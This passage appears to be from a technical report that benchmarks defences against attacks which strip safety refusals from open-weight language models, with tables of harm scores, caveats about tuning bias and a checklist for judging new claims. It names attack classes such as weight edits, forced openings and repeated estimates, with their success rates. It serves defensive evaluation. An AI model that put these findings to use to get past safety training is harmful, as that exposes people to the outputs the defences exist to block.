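| ART | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.667 | 0.614 | 0.607 | 0.452 | 0.527 | 0.370 | 0.556 |
| LAT | 0.087 | 0.620 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.533 | 0.710 | 0.662 | 0.564 | 0.517 |
| Booster | 0.483 | 0.394 | 0.699 | 0.039 | 0.552 | 0.634 | 0.504 | 0.485 | 0.474 |
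| Undefended | 0.376 | 0.512 | 0.660 | 0.251 | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.618 | 0.339 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.436 | 0.426 | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.292 | 0.379 | 0.293 | 0.417 | 0.391 |
| AMRA | 0.557 | 0.369 | 0.083 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.230 | – | 0.567 | 0.378 |

AMRA has no score on Phi-4 because it can't edit that model's structure. On the other seven models, the undefended average is 0.448, so AMRA still did worse than no defence.

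INSEP ranked first on all eight models. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of them, and every other rival defence did so on at least two. ReFAT's mean harm over all attacks and models was 0.586, compared with 0.499 without a defence, so its low scores don't come from broken replies.

INSEP's lead is less certain on Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and OLMo-2-13B, where its margin over the runner-up is less than twice the standard error calculated from three training runs of each defence. On Mistral-7B, it leads ART by only about 0.02.

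When the composite uses the strongest attack instead of the average, INSEP's mean score falls from 0.799 to 0.741. ART comes second with 0.403, and the undefended models average 0.170. INSEP again leads on every model except Mistral-7B, where it scores 0.559 and RR scores 0.581. A developer would probably not choose RR for that lead, because 38 percent of the RR model's replies to the quality test were incoherent. But INSEP's worst-case harm on Mistral-7B was 0.373, by far its highest on any of the eight models, which suggests that it also protects Mistral-7B less well than the others.

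### How far to trust the ranking

The developers of INSEP, the winning defence, also chose its default settings, the attacks and the scoring. The rival defences mostly ran at their published default settings, which their developers had chosen for other models and sometimes for other attacks.

ART was at a particular disadvantage because its published learning rate, according to Brugere and colleagues, suits training the whole model and is too low for the small set of added weights they trained. They raised the rate on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B but left it unchanged on the other six models. Those six include both models on which ART scored below the undefended version.

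The search for better settings described earlier shows how much the defaults matter. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B results for every defence except LAT and Booster, which had training problems.

| Defence | Default composite | Best composite after search |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 |
| RR | 0.459 | 0.763 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 |

RR and AMRA went from scoring below the undefended model to scoring well above it, and both overtook ART. INSEP stayed first. As noted earlier, selection inflates all the searched scores.

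The tuned RR model also failed against the original single-direction edit, with a harm score of 0.824, slightly worse than no defence. The search that selected it had rated candidates on only two of the five attacks. By the worst-case formula, it would score about 0.16. The tuned AMRA model would score about 0.73, not far below INSEP's 0.776 at default settings, although AMRA's results varied greatly between training runs. The ranking is therefore good evidence that INSEP beats these rivals under these attacks, but weak evidence of how the rivals compare with each other.

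Only part of INSEP's success comes from its central idea, separation. In another set of runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 0.878. Without the separation term and the selection of easily separated prompts, it scored 0.692, still above ART's default result. Separation accounts for a little under half of the improvement over the undefended model. The rest comes from more ordinary training to preserve behaviour, which could be used in other defences. For example, adding INSEP's forced-opening term to ReFAT reduced harm under the forced-opening attack from 0.532 to 0.199.

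The benchmark leaves out extended refusal, DeepRefusal and DDO, which appeared after Brugere and colleagues ran their tests. Muhamed and colleagues did not test INSEP, extended refusal or DeepRefusal. Neither group tested both INSEP and DDO, so their results don't show which is the better defence.

The obvious next tests are to attack INSEP with the repeated estimates that got past DDO, and to run the stronger attacks against DDO on models other than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

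The figures in this report for INSEP, DDO and Fool's Gold all come from the defences' own developers. They report some unfavourable results, including Russinovich's finding that further training on hazardous answers greatly weakens Fool's Gold. Reporting them makes the developers' work more credible, but it doesn't replace a test by someone with no stake in the result.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

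| Question | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did the testers use more than one class of attack? | SEAM was built against fine-tuning, but a weight edit succeeded on 98% of prompts |
| Could the attacker try again after the first failure? | Success against DDO rose from 1.8% to 65% with repeated estimates and more varied decoys |
| How many edited copies counted as one attack? | TAR's rate on BeaverTails was 6% with one copy and 26% with 96 |
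| Did the released model still answer harmless prompts? | ReFAT answered 60% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 95% for the original |
| Do the best figures all belong to one version of the defence? | DDO's versions trade protection against one attack for protection against another |
| Did the defence work on unrelated models? | RR stopped nearly all single-estimate attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and almost none on Gemma-2-9B |
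| Did the rivals get suitable settings? | A search raised RR's composite on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.459 to 0.763 |
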